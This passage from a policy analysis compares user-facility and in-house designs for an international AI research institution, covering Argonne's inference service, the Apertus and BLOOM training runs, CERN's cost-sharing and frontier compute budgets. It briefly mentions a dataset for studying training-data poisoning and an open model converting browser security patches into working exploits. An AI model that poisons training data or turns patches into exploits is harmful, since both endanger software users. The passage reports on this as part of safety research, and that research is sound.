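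Argonne's inference service had roughly 35 models, with about ten loaded at any time, according to *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026). The August 2026 list in *ALCF Inference Service* (Salim, 2026) includes open models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia, specialised models for astronomy and genetics, and AuroraGPT, a family of models that Argonne developed itself. One version of AuroraGPT has 7 billion weights, far fewer than Meta's largest Llama model.

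People with Argonne or ALCF accounts can log in to the service, which presumably includes foreign teams with an INCITE award on Aurora. Other US Department of Energy laboratories can get access on request, according to ALCF's *AI Inference*. Woodie counted 12 laboratories whose researchers could use the service through the Genesis Mission, the department's AI programme.

Users can query the models but can't read activations, and ALCF's public instructions offer no fine-tuning. ALCF reserves ten nodes for the service on Sophia, one of the clusters it runs on. Five keep popular models loaded, and five rotate through the rest. Someone who asks for a model that isn't loaded may wait 10 to 15 minutes, and the system unloads it after two idle hours. Users with an active allocation can submit up to 150,000 requests in one batch. Capacity could grow a lot, since Salim also lists Tara, a machine with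 672 nodes of four GPUs each, compared with 80 GPUs across Sophia's ten nodes.

*Deploying AI Inference Services at ALCF* (Tanikanti, Uram and colleagues, November 2025) lists generating synthetic data for science as the service's largest use. That has little to do with safety, but the service would suit some kinds of safety testing. According to ALCF, researchers in one evaluation sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished about 40% faster than if they had set up each model by hand. ALCF also presents its models as more stable than commercial ones, which can change without notice. Bucknall and Trager asked for this kind of stability, and a host that holds the weights can provide it with some storage.

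### Where the models come from

NDIF and Argonne both rely mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A facility can host these without negotiating with their developers, offer any level of access up to a copy of the weights, and keep a version for decades. It usually can't offer the training data, because most developers don't publish it. Models with published training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, aren't frontier models.

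A developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can keep its next model closed. Meta's Llama models are prominent in both services, yet Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen 3 model in July 2025, then offered Qwen 3.6 Plus through an API in March 2026.

The choice of open models can also become political. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the highest score among the models that Epoch AI's table marks as open-weight. Salim's list includes no model from a Chinese developer, although an earlier guide, ALCF's *Using an inference endpoint*, listed DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model. It is unclear whether security concerns or a more routine reason explains the change. An international institution would need a rule on Chinese models, because excluding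 them would leave it well behind the best open ones.

A facility could instead borrow closed models from companies, which is the only way to study the systems that most people use. GovAI suggests that a neutral third party, rather than the company, could decide which uses of a model to permit. An international institution with a good reputation could make borrowing easier, because companies might trust it to vet researchers and would not have to judge each request themselves.

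The company could still refuse to lend the model, allow only queries, or replace the model halfway through a project. A contract can fix the version and the duration, but the company could decline to renew it, and would have a motive to do so after an embarrassing finding. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary audit of a leading closed model that had gone much beyond queries. Governments could require companies to open widely used models to outside study, an option GovAI also raises.

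The remaining source is the institution's own training runs. Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. The largest request that EuroHPC allows on MareNostrum 5 comes to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training estimates leave out failed runs and small experiments before the final run, and the institution would also need engineers as good as Moonshot's.

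If the institution succeeded in training its own model, the result would be about as good as one it could have downloaded for free. It would also gain the training data and checkpoints, which matter to anyone studying how faults arise. To surpass the open-weight models, it would need something closer to the estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-5, which is eleven times the largest EuroHPC request. It would also need a permanent staff of model builders, which would make it partly an in-house laboratory.

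| Source | Most access the facility can offer | Who can end the supply | Research it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | A copy of the weights | Developers, for future models only | Interpretability, tests of safeguards, misuse of downloadable models |
| Closed models on loan | Whatever the company agrees to | The company | Audits of widely used systems |
| The institution's own models | Everything, including data and checkpoints | Its funders | How abilities and faults arise in training |

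### Does a four-month lag matter?

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

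Four months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities, which are among the most important for safety. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. That would turn four months into seven or eight. All these figures also count from a closed model's public release, and the company's own staff have it earlier.

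A facility can fall much further behind the frontier than the best open models do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Argonne offers, scores 140.8, about the level that OpenAI's closed o3-mini reached in January 2025, a year and a half before Salim's list. Argonne also hosts newer models, including Google's Gemma 4, which has no score in Epoch AI's table, so its best model may be closer to the frontier than gpt-oss-120b is. A facility that wants to stay within four months of the frontier has to install new models as soon as they appear.

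For interpretability and developing new test methods, the lag hardly matters. Most of the papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed studied models far weaker than the best open ones available. Slow procedures can also delay research more than the lag. An INCITE team waits more than six months between the application deadline and its first day on the machine, then works for a year or more. By the time it publishes, its model will be old whether or not it started four months behind.

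Open models are also good enough for some alarming experiments. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so research on it deals with a danger that already exists.

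Closing the lag between open and closed models wouldn't help with an audit of a particular closed model, because even an open model that matched it exactly on every test could have different faults.

The lag matters most for early warning. If a dangerous new ability appears first in a closed model, a facility with only open models will find it only when everyone else can download a model that has it. A facility that could test the closed model on release would have roughly four to seven months to warn governments and help software companies prepare. To give that warning, an institution has to borrow closed models quickly or build frontier models itself.

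## How an in-house laboratory builds a frontier model

An institution that can't use another developer's frontier model has to train its own. The leading companies publish little about how they do this, but two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, documented almost every step of building their language model, Apertus. They trained it in 2025 on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The larger version has 70 billion weights and the smaller has 8 billion. Apertus isn't a frontier model, but frontier companies go through much the same stages on a far larger scale.

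### From raw text to a released model

The laboratory first collects text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes gathering 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, in 1,811 languages. The team filtered out personal information and toxic passages, and removed every website whose owner had asked popular AI crawlers to stay away. Most developers follow only the requests that were in place when a site was copied, but the Apertus team also applied the requests of January 2025 to older copies.

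Even web crawling can disrupt a shared facility. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that crawling from CSCS, partly to check site owners' wishes, set off alarms at internet providers because the traffic looked like an attack. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, they would have cut off scientists who had nothing to do with AI.

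The laboratory next runs small experiments, because testing every idea on the full model would take too much computing time. The Apertus team started from a standard model with 1.5 billion weights, changed one feature at a time, and trained each version on 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the final amount. They compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A different method of adjusting the weights cut the loss from 2.037 to 2.002, and a new formula inside each layer cut it to 1.997. With all the successful changes together, a model with 3 billion weights needed 30 to 40% fewer tokens to match the standard one. If that saving carried over to the full model, it amounted to roughly 3 million GPU-hours.

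Small experiments can mislead. The builders of BLOOM, a 2022 open model with 176 billion weights, ran most of their tests on models with 1.3 billion. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) notes that later research found a change in behaviour above 6.7 billion weights, which puts that shortcut in doubt. A careful laboratory therefore repeats promising experiments on larger models, which gets expensive.

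Pretraining is the long run in which the full model learns from all the text. On Alps the run for the 70-billion-weight model took about three months and over 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs. The GPUs have to work in step, so one faulty node can stop them all. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and restarted from the latest one after a failure. Early on, nodes often crashed because of an operating-system bug that had a published fix in 2022, but the newest version CSCS had approved for Alps still lacked it. Other scientists' jobs also slowed the shared storage, until CSCS moved the training data to faster disks. Late in the run the team tried less precise arithmetic, which was 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the loss jumped and they had to go back.

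A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. During reinforcement learning, the cluster has to run many copies of the model while also training it.

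Reinforcement learning on Alps exposed a fault that small tests would almost never show. Programs on the same node picked random numbers to identify themselves, and occasionally two picked the same one. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% on one node, but the chance of at least one clash across 256 nodes was about 79% (1 − 0.994²⁵⁶). Long jobs were impractical until CSCS's engineers fixed the fault.

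Developers evaluate a model throughout training and at the end. The Apertus team tested its model's general knowledge, instruction-following, safety and tendency to repeat training text word for word. A frontier company would also test for dangerous abilities, and it can train the model further if the results are bad. Hernández-Cano and colleagues still warn that Apertus may invent facts or produce toxic text.

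The last decision is what to release. The Apertus team published the weights, the checkpoints, the code and the scripts that rebuild the training data. BLOOM's builders published the weights under a licence that lists 13 forbidden uses. An in-house laboratory has all the options described in the previous section, including releasing nothing.

### Most of the compute goes elsewhere

The final training run takes only a small part of a company's research compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 2026), Denain and Wu put the share that went to the final runs of released models at 9.6%. They also reported shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public and disclosed their spending.

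All three figures are rough. The OpenAI estimate relies on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, although that understates the true figure because spending on video research stays in the total. Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic training data, basic research, and training models the companies never released.

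BLOOM, which was built outside the industry, provides a rough check. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and that intermediate runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. The final run's share is higher than at the companies, perhaps because BLOOM's builders stayed close to methods that others had already shown to work.

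These shares affect how much compute an institution has to budget for. At MiniMax's share, Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours would imply a total of about 27 million, and at OpenAI's share about 62 million. Alps has 10,752 GPUs of the type that trained Apertus, which could supply 94 million GPU-hours in a year of continuous use. An institution that divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024 would need two thirds of those GPUs for a year to produce one model of Apertus's size.

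### Why one team has an advantage

Suppose an institution has 60 million GPU-hours a year and spends a tenth of them on final runs. One team could use 54 million for experiments and 6 million to train a model like Apertus. If the institution instead divided the hours equally among ten outside teams that split their time the same way, each would have 5.4 million for experiments and 600,000 for a final run, which would produce a much smaller model. The teams would also repeat many of each other's experiments, because all ten would need to answer the same early questions about data and training methods.

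A team with its own cluster avoids the queues and deadlines that make fixed allocations awkward for large training runs. It can run hundreds of small jobs, stop them when the big run is ready, and restart them afterwards. Continuous use also lets engineers learn how a machine behaves. CSCS's staff spent months finding faults in Alps that appeared only when thousands of GPUs worked on one job, and the next large run there should benefit.

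But the companies' spending is an imperfect guide to a public laboratory's. OpenAI explores methods nobody has tried, whereas a follower can read what worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to confirm or reject it. Ten teams that published their results quickly would also waste less, and they might try a wider range of ideas than one team would.

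The argument shows that model builders need a large cluster for a long time and the freedom to change plans, but not that the institution has to employ them. A university team could have the same access and freedom if a host granted them. BLOOM and Apertus are useful tests of this because their builders came from outside the computing centres.

### BLOOM and Apertus

BLOOM began in France with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. The company Hugging Face and language researchers in France started the project, called BigScience, and then opened it to others. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed in 30 working groups. A very large, loose collaboration can therefore prepare a model. Much of the preparation suited this kind of collaboration because fluent speakers of many languages could choose sources and tune the text filters for their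 own language.

The training run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months and went smoothly. One or two GPUs failed each week, and spare nodes took over. The team had learned from an earlier trial on older GPUs, in which a model with 104 billion weights had repeatedly become unstable and failed beyond recovery.

While BLOOM was training, other researchers published results on how much text a model needs for its size. By those results, BLOOM should have had roughly ten times as much text as it did. Its builders had prepared about 341 billion tokens and could add only 25 billion more, by repeating some of them. Any laboratory can choose the wrong size, but one with its own cluster can train a corrected model soon afterwards.

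The Apertus team was smaller. Its 17 core members all worked at EPFL or ETH Zurich, and about 70 other people contributed, 13 of them from CSCS. Preparation began in 2024, pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, and the team released Apertus in early September.

CSCS was formally the host and the universities were its users, but it did far more than an ordinary computing centre. Its engineers rewrote a slow piece of the model's code, repaired drivers and put up screens around their offices showing the run's progress. They could also move nodes between groups of users by changing labels in the management software, which let CSCS add GPUs as the release deadline approached and keep the run going at a minimum pace when other urgent work filled the machine. Each job still had a time limit, so the team's scripts saved the model shortly before the limit and a new job continued the training.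 The team had planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and was able to continue to 15 trillion.

| | BLOOM (2022) | Apertus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Jean Zay, France | Alps, Switzerland |
| Weights | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| GPUs | 384 | Up to 4,096 |
| Length of final run | 3.5 months | About 3 months |
| GPU-hours | 1.1 million | Over 6 million |
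| Estimated FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Large closed model for comparison | GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Closed model's compute was larger by | About 50 times | About 80 times |

The FLOP estimates for BLOOM and Apertus use a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Each weight is used in about two operations when the model reads a token, and in about four more when training calculates how to change the weight. For Apertus, this estimate agrees with the measured speed of the run, which was about 30% of the chips' peak, close to the 35% assumed earlier for large runs.

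Public machines can produce large language models, and the people who build them do not have to work for the host. The compute used in these public runs grew sixteenfold in three years. The largest company runs grew faster, from about 50 times as much compute as the public runs to about 80 times as much.

The builders also make only limited claims about quality. Le Scao and colleagues call BLOOM's results competitive, but they compared it mostly with other open models and left out GPT-3. On some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, BLOOM did well above chance, but so did GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim that, among models of similar size, Apertus comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and sometimes beats models whose developers publish only the weights. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month before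 Apertus, used an estimated ten times as much training compute.

Compute doesn't fully explain why Apertus trails the leading open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, which by Epoch AI's estimate took about as much compute to train. Apertus's strict data rules and the choice to give about 40% of its training text to languages other than English probably both hurt its performance. The team also ran out of time for experiments. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a training run, which improves the model. The large Apertus model gained less from this than expected. Its builders suspect that the adjustments had been too small all along, but the tight schedule kept them from trying other values at full scale. Companies use much of their compute for experiments of this kind.

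The EU has planned a larger public attempt. In June 2026, a group led by the Italian company Domyn won a competition to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The rules called for more than 400 billion weights (Pala, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, 2026). That is nearly six times as many as Apertus has, but the compute may grow much less because EuroHPC JU expects designs that use only some of their weights for each token.

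The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. That share would cover a training run the size of Apertus's if EuroHPC's machines together had about two and a half times the yearly output of Alps, which they probably do. Covering Grok 4's run would take about 200 times the yearly output of Alps, far more than they have. EuroHPC JU nevertheless wants the model to outperform the state of the art on a range of tasks. That might be achievable in some European languages but is a very ambitious target for general ability.

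### CERN and Mistral's Flare

A research institution can also bring in a company to help build a model. On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop what CERN calls a Large Physics Model, for analysing collisions at the LHC. CNA reports that the model, named Flare, will use the same idea as the language models behind chatbots but learn from collision data.

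Physicists currently pass detector signals through a chain of specialised programs. One program might reconstruct particle tracks, and another might identify the particles. CERN and Mistral want to train a single model on billions of simulated collisions and use it for the whole chain. They also want it to flag unexpected signals and help assess designs for future detectors. Simulations are good training data because physicists know exactly which particles they put in and can check the model's answers.

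CERN, which people cite as the precedent for an AI institution that builds its own models, went to Mistral for expertise in training large models, even though it has physicists, computing experience and about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of stored LHC data. The arrangement is closer to joint development than to buying a product, and CERN says the results should serve the whole physics community. An international AI institution could do the same for models it needs but has no staff to build.

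Flare is a weak precedent for frontier models, however, because it is a specialised tool and Mistral gives up little by sharing it. It is also only a plan for now, and the partners disclosed neither a budget nor a timeline (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). It is unclear who would own the weights, or whether CERN could retrain the model without Mistral.

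### Whether a public laboratory could catch up

Many people doubt that a public laboratory could match the leading companies, and the compute figures support this doubt. If all 10,752 of those GPUs on Alps worked on one model for a year at Apertus's speed, they would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, and no capacity would be left for experiments. Meanwhile, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

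Efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Epoch AI points out that laboratories with little compute have strong reasons to find such methods, and can take risks on unusual ideas because they lose less when a run fails. DeepSeek has produced several efficient methods. But researchers also need a lot of compute to test whether a new method works at a large scale, so laboratories with more compute have an advantage in research as well as in training.

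A follower can also catch up by training its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. An institution that belongs to several governments could hardly do that without permission. It could still learn from published papers and open models, but those lag behind what the companies know privately.

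One reply is that a public laboratory should specialise instead of entering this race. It could build models for science, as CERN intends to, or models that outsiders have more reason to trust. The European project OpenEuroLLM has chosen the second approach and promises a series of open models that comply with EU rules and cover many European languages.

Apertus is the best evidence that specialising can produce something the companies don't offer. To stop the model from memorising its training text, the team left about 2% of the tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, which leaves gaps in what the model learns of any passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this largely worked even for text the model had seen 128 times. The project also published a set of artificial texts for studying memorisation and data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material in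 the training data. Only the people who train a model can run that sort of experiment properly, because it requires control over the training data. A safety institution could train several versions of a model that differ only in the fault it wants to study.

A laboratory that specialised would get little early warning of dangerous abilities. Its findings about trustworthiness might also not carry over from small models to large ones, just as BLOOM's small experiments were an uncertain guide to BLOOM. It would therefore still need access to the companies' models to check its results. It would need much less compute than a laboratory that tried to match the companies, though, judging by Apertus, even a modest model takes several million GPU-hours and engineers who work on the machine for months.

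## What each design costs and who pays

Under either design, an institution has to buy chips, house them, power them and hire people to keep them running. The designs differ mainly in who pays for the research. At a user facility, the users' home institutions pay their salaries and do most of the work of collecting and cleaning data, whereas an in-house laboratory has to pay for all of this itself.

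| Cost line | User-facility design | In-house design |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling, power supply | Institution | Institution |
| Chips and the network between them | Institution | Institution |
| Replacing the chips | Institution, when users need better ones | Institution, as often as its rivals do |
| Electricity | Institution | Institution |
| Host staff | Institution | Institution |
| Researchers' pay | Home institutions | Institution |
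| Data | Home institutions, mostly | Institution |
| Experiments before a final run | Machine time from the institution, labour from home institutions | Institution |

Experiments use the same chips as the final training run, so they don't require a separate purchase, but they largely determine how many chips an in-house laboratory needs. If a laboratory needs the same split of compute as OpenAI had in 2024, budgeting only for the final run will give it about a tenth of the compute it needs.

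### A computing centre's bill

CSCS, the Swiss centre that hosted Apertus, is a user facility with public accounts. It spent 65.5 million Swiss francs in 2025, according to its *Finance & Resources Extract 2025*. The spending was split almost equally between investments (21.7 million), personnel (21.8 million) and other expenses (22 million, including 10.3 million for energy). Its accounts have no line for the pay of the researchers who used its machines.

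One year's spending is a poor guide to a computing centre's costs because centres buy equipment in bursts. CSCS invested 12.6 million francs in 2022 and 63.3 million in 2024. Over the four years to 2025 it spent about 292 million, 46% of it on investments and 26% on personnel. An institution with the same income every year would have to save or borrow for each new machine.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) gets most of its income from Swiss public money. ETH Zurich and the board that oversees Switzerland's federal technology institutes provided 52.3 million of its 65.6 million francs. Researchers outside Switzerland used 9% of the node-hours in its main user programme. A national centre can afford to give foreign researchers some access, but an international one would need an agreement on how much each country pays and how much machine time its researchers get.

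### CERN's accounts and the costs outside them

In 2025 CERN had revenue of 1,438 million francs, 85% of it from member states, and spent 1,398 million. It divides its spending into 651 million for personnel and 748 million for materials, but "materials" includes 117 million for fellows and graduates and 37 million for visiting and other associated researchers. Spending on people was therefore about 57% of the total. Energy and water cost 91 million, less than 7%.

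CERN spends a small share of its money on its best-known experiments. It spent 18.2 million francs on ATLAS, 17.0 million on CMS, 15.2 million on ALICE and 13.1 million on LHCb. The total of 63 million was 4.5% of its expenses and about half of what it spent to run and maintain the LHC. It spent another 51 million on upgrades to the LHC detectors.

Outside institutes pay most of the rest, under an arrangement that Wells (2022) traces to the 1980s. They mostly contribute equipment, sometimes with cash for shared parts. *LHC Cost* (Cid Vidal) quotes a 2009 CERN guide that puts CERN's share of the materials budget at 20% for CMS and LHCb, 16% for ALICE and 14% for ATLAS.

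The institutes also share the running costs. At CMS, each institute pays towards the common costs based on how many of its scientists take part, and maintains the equipment it is responsible for, according to slides from LHC Days in Split (2004), a conference in Croatia. This lets small countries join cheaply. Croatia's whole contribution to building CMS was 329,000 francs.

CERN's member states pay both through CERN and through their own research funders. According to the UK Parliament's *Large Hadron Collider*, a minister's written answer from 2004, the UK had spent £214.6 million on the machine and £67.3 million on the detectors through CERN since 1995, plus £80.1 million of domestic money on the detectors. The United States, which isn't a member, contributed $200 million to the LHC and $331 million to the ATLAS and CMS detectors, according to Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory.

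Finland illustrates the cost to home institutions. Its 2026 fee to CERN is 15.2 million francs, according to CERN's table of contributions. The Finnish CMS programme also has more than 40 people at home. *CMS programme overview, computing and forward physics projects* (Österberg, 2026) gives a budget of about €340,000 a year for the analysis and operations project, one of the programme's four, and about €100,000 for the programme's leader. The programme also relies on one European and three national grants. According to Helsinki Institute of Physics' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Finland's research council is paying for the equipment that Finnish groups will contribute to the CMS and ALICE upgrades.

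Nobody publishes the total for all countries, but the salaries alone must be large. At the end of 2025, 3,283 doctoral students worked on the LHC experiments. A fellow or graduate costs CERN about 98,000 francs a year. Employing all those students at that rate would cost CERN about 320 million francs a year, five times what it spends on the four experiments. Students probably cost less than fellows, but the estimate leaves out every professor, postdoc and engineer among the users.

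The arrangement exposes the host to partners' delays. CERN expected 12.7 million francs in special contributions to the LHC upgrade in 2025 but recorded 6.1 million, because partners had fallen behind on magnets from Japan and cavities from the US. A Canadian team needs those cavities for its own part. Late deliveries would hurt an AI institution more, since chips lose value as better ones come out.

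Fees are more dependable, at least from full members. CERN's full members pay in proportion to national income, according to the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council, which puts the British share at 16%. Germany pays 20% and France 13%. At the end of 2025, full members owed CERN 0.1% of their contributions, while associate members owed half of theirs. When CERN waived Ukraine's contribution of a million francs for 2025, the other members covered it.

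An AI institution could copy only part of CERN's cost-sharing arrangement. Universities would probably pay their own researchers to use a free cluster, as they do at CSCS, but they would have less reason to contribute equipment. A piece of the ATLAS detector is useless outside ATLAS, so an institute that wants the data has to build its part and install it there, whereas a university that buys chips can use them on its own campus.

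### What €31.5 billion would buy

CFG's *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, has the most detailed budget for an institution that builds its own frontier models. It recommends €30–35 billion over three years for a European institution, and its itemized costs add up to €31.5 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each |
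| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Network between chips | €5 billion | 43% on top of the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% use |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The figures don't quite follow from the assumptions. At the stated price and usage, with a quarter extra for cooling, 470 megawatts of electricity would cost about €0.9 billion over three years, not €1.5 billion. The network would cost €5.6 billion, not €5 billion. The two differences cancel out in the total.

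Buildings and equipment account for 78% of the cost and staff for only 14%, even though the assumed cost per person is more than twice the 214,000 francs CERN spends per staff member on average. If 2,000 of the 3,000 staff were researchers, a user facility with the same machine would leave home institutions to pay the €3 billion for them, but it would still need €28.5 billion. A user facility therefore saves little by employing fewer people, and is much cheaper only if it can manage with a smaller machine.

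Juijn and colleagues don't list data as a separate cost or include replacement chips after the third year. Buildings and power equipment would last longer than three years, so a second three-year period might cost less if the institution didn't need a bigger machine.

The three-year budget of €31.5 billion averages €10.5 billion a year, about seven times CERN's spending. The total is roughly ten times the €3 billion that Cid Vidal gives for the LHC machine, though that older figure would be higher at today's prices. At $1.15 to the euro, €10.5 billion is about $12 billion, a quarter of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI presumably uses much of its compute to serve customers, and the European institution would spend most of its money at the start. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion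 a year, so the whole budget equals about two weeks of it.

The machine would still be powerful. A GB200 unit contains two GPUs, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, 400,000 GPUs would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. If the institution divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, its final training runs would get about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. Juijn and colleagues wanted the machine by 2026, and it would have been competitive if built on time.

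### The cost of staying at the frontier

The frontier moves, and the budget has to move with it. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows g times a year, and a euro buys h times as much compute each year. After t years, a frontier run needs gᵗ times as much compute as today, and each euro buys hᵗ times as much, so:

- spending needed to keep up = today's spending × (g/h)ᵗ
- share of the frontier that a flat budget can reach = (h/g)ᵗ

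Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The evidence for h is weaker. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a secondary source, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that compute efficiency improves by about 37% a year, which makes h about 1.37. This estimate needs some caution because the same page contradicts Epoch AI's figure for g, but h affects the result less than g does.

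| Yearly growth in frontier compute | Spending must grow each year by | Flat budget's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.4 times | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 times | 3.6 times | 27% | 8% | 2% |
| 4 times | 2.9 times | 34% | 12% | 4% |
| 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 55% | 30% | 16% |

With the central values, an institution that starts level with the frontier on an annual budget of €10.5 billion would need about €38 billion annually after one year and about €510 billion after three to keep up. No group of governments would pay that. If the budget stayed flat, the institution's largest training run would be 8% of the size of a frontier run after two years.

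The formula understates how fast an institution's share falls if it buys its chips once, as in the European proposal, because it assumes that the money always buys the newest chips. Chips bought at the start don't improve, so their share falls by the full factor of five each year, to 4% after two years. If the 5× trend continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run in July 2027 would take 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than the European machine could perform in a year.

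In another respect, the formula overstates how fast an institution's spending must grow. Companies have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. An institution that did the same would get more compute per run from the same chips, though it would have less left for experiments. Its spending on chips would then have to grow about 2.6 times a year instead of 3.6. But Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and sees economic reasons not to go beyond that.

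Growth of five times a year can't last indefinitely either. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, by Epoch AI's count. The leading companies can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. Once they have most of the chips, their growth should slow towards the rate of chip production. Even at that rate, which the bottom row of the table uses, a flat budget falls to 16% of the frontier in three years.

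There are some signs that g is already lower for individual runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the trend implies that someone should have trained a model with five times as much compute by July 2026. Perhaps a company did but hasn't disclosed it. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 but took only about an eighth of its estimated compute. It also seems to have taken less than GPT-4.5, a larger model OpenAI released earlier in 2025.

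A small share of the frontier's compute doesn't mean an equally small share of its abilities. Kimi K2.5 used about 1% of Grok 4's estimated compute and was still among the best open models of early 2026. A public laboratory on a flat budget might at best do something similar. That would be a respectable result, but not the one €31.5 billion is meant to buy.

### Working below the frontier

Ageing hardware is less of a problem for a user facility than for an in-house lab. CERN still runs its older accelerators, the PS and the SPS, and spent 118 million francs on them in 2025, almost as much as on the LHC. They supply the LHC with particles and also serve experiments that don't need the highest energies. An ageing AI cluster would still suit climate researchers, doctoral students and most people who study how models work.

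An in-house laboratory has more to lose because its main product is a model, and people who want a good model will download a better one for free. Juijn and colleagues make a commercial version of this argument. They expect a winner-takes-most market, in which a slightly worse model finds almost no users, and conclude that a large investment is safer than a small one. They include a graph of returns against investment but say its numbers are only illustrative. Their argument is about selling products, whereas a safety finding keeps some value even if a rival's model scores higher on a test.

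Juijn and colleagues also propose three to ten research programmes on neglected routes to trustworthy AI, rather than copying the American companies. One such route is building systems that provably stay within set limits. A laboratory could work on these routes for years with far less compute than a frontier training run needs. But they expect that any successful route will need a lot of compute to become competitive, so this approach may only postpone the cost.

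The user facility looks less favourable when its purpose is safety research. Bucknall and Trager's interviews showed that some of this research needs the most capable models, and so does early warning. A facility that offered only old models couldn't support this work, even if it served other users well.

The facility wouldn't have to pay for a frontier training run to do it, though. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, as explained earlier. Suppose a model uses a trillion weights for each token, and testers hold a million conversations with it, each 10,000 tokens long:

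2 × 10¹² weights × 10¹⁰ tokens = 2 × 10²² FLOP

That is 25,000 times less than the estimate for Grok 4's training. Chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one, and research on a model's internals adds to the total, but even a hundredfold increase would leave the testing far below the training estimate.

The main obstacle to testing is getting permission to use the model. Research that requires training at frontier scale, such as studying how a dangerous ability arises during pretraining, is limited mainly by money. Neither design can sustain that research on a flat budget.

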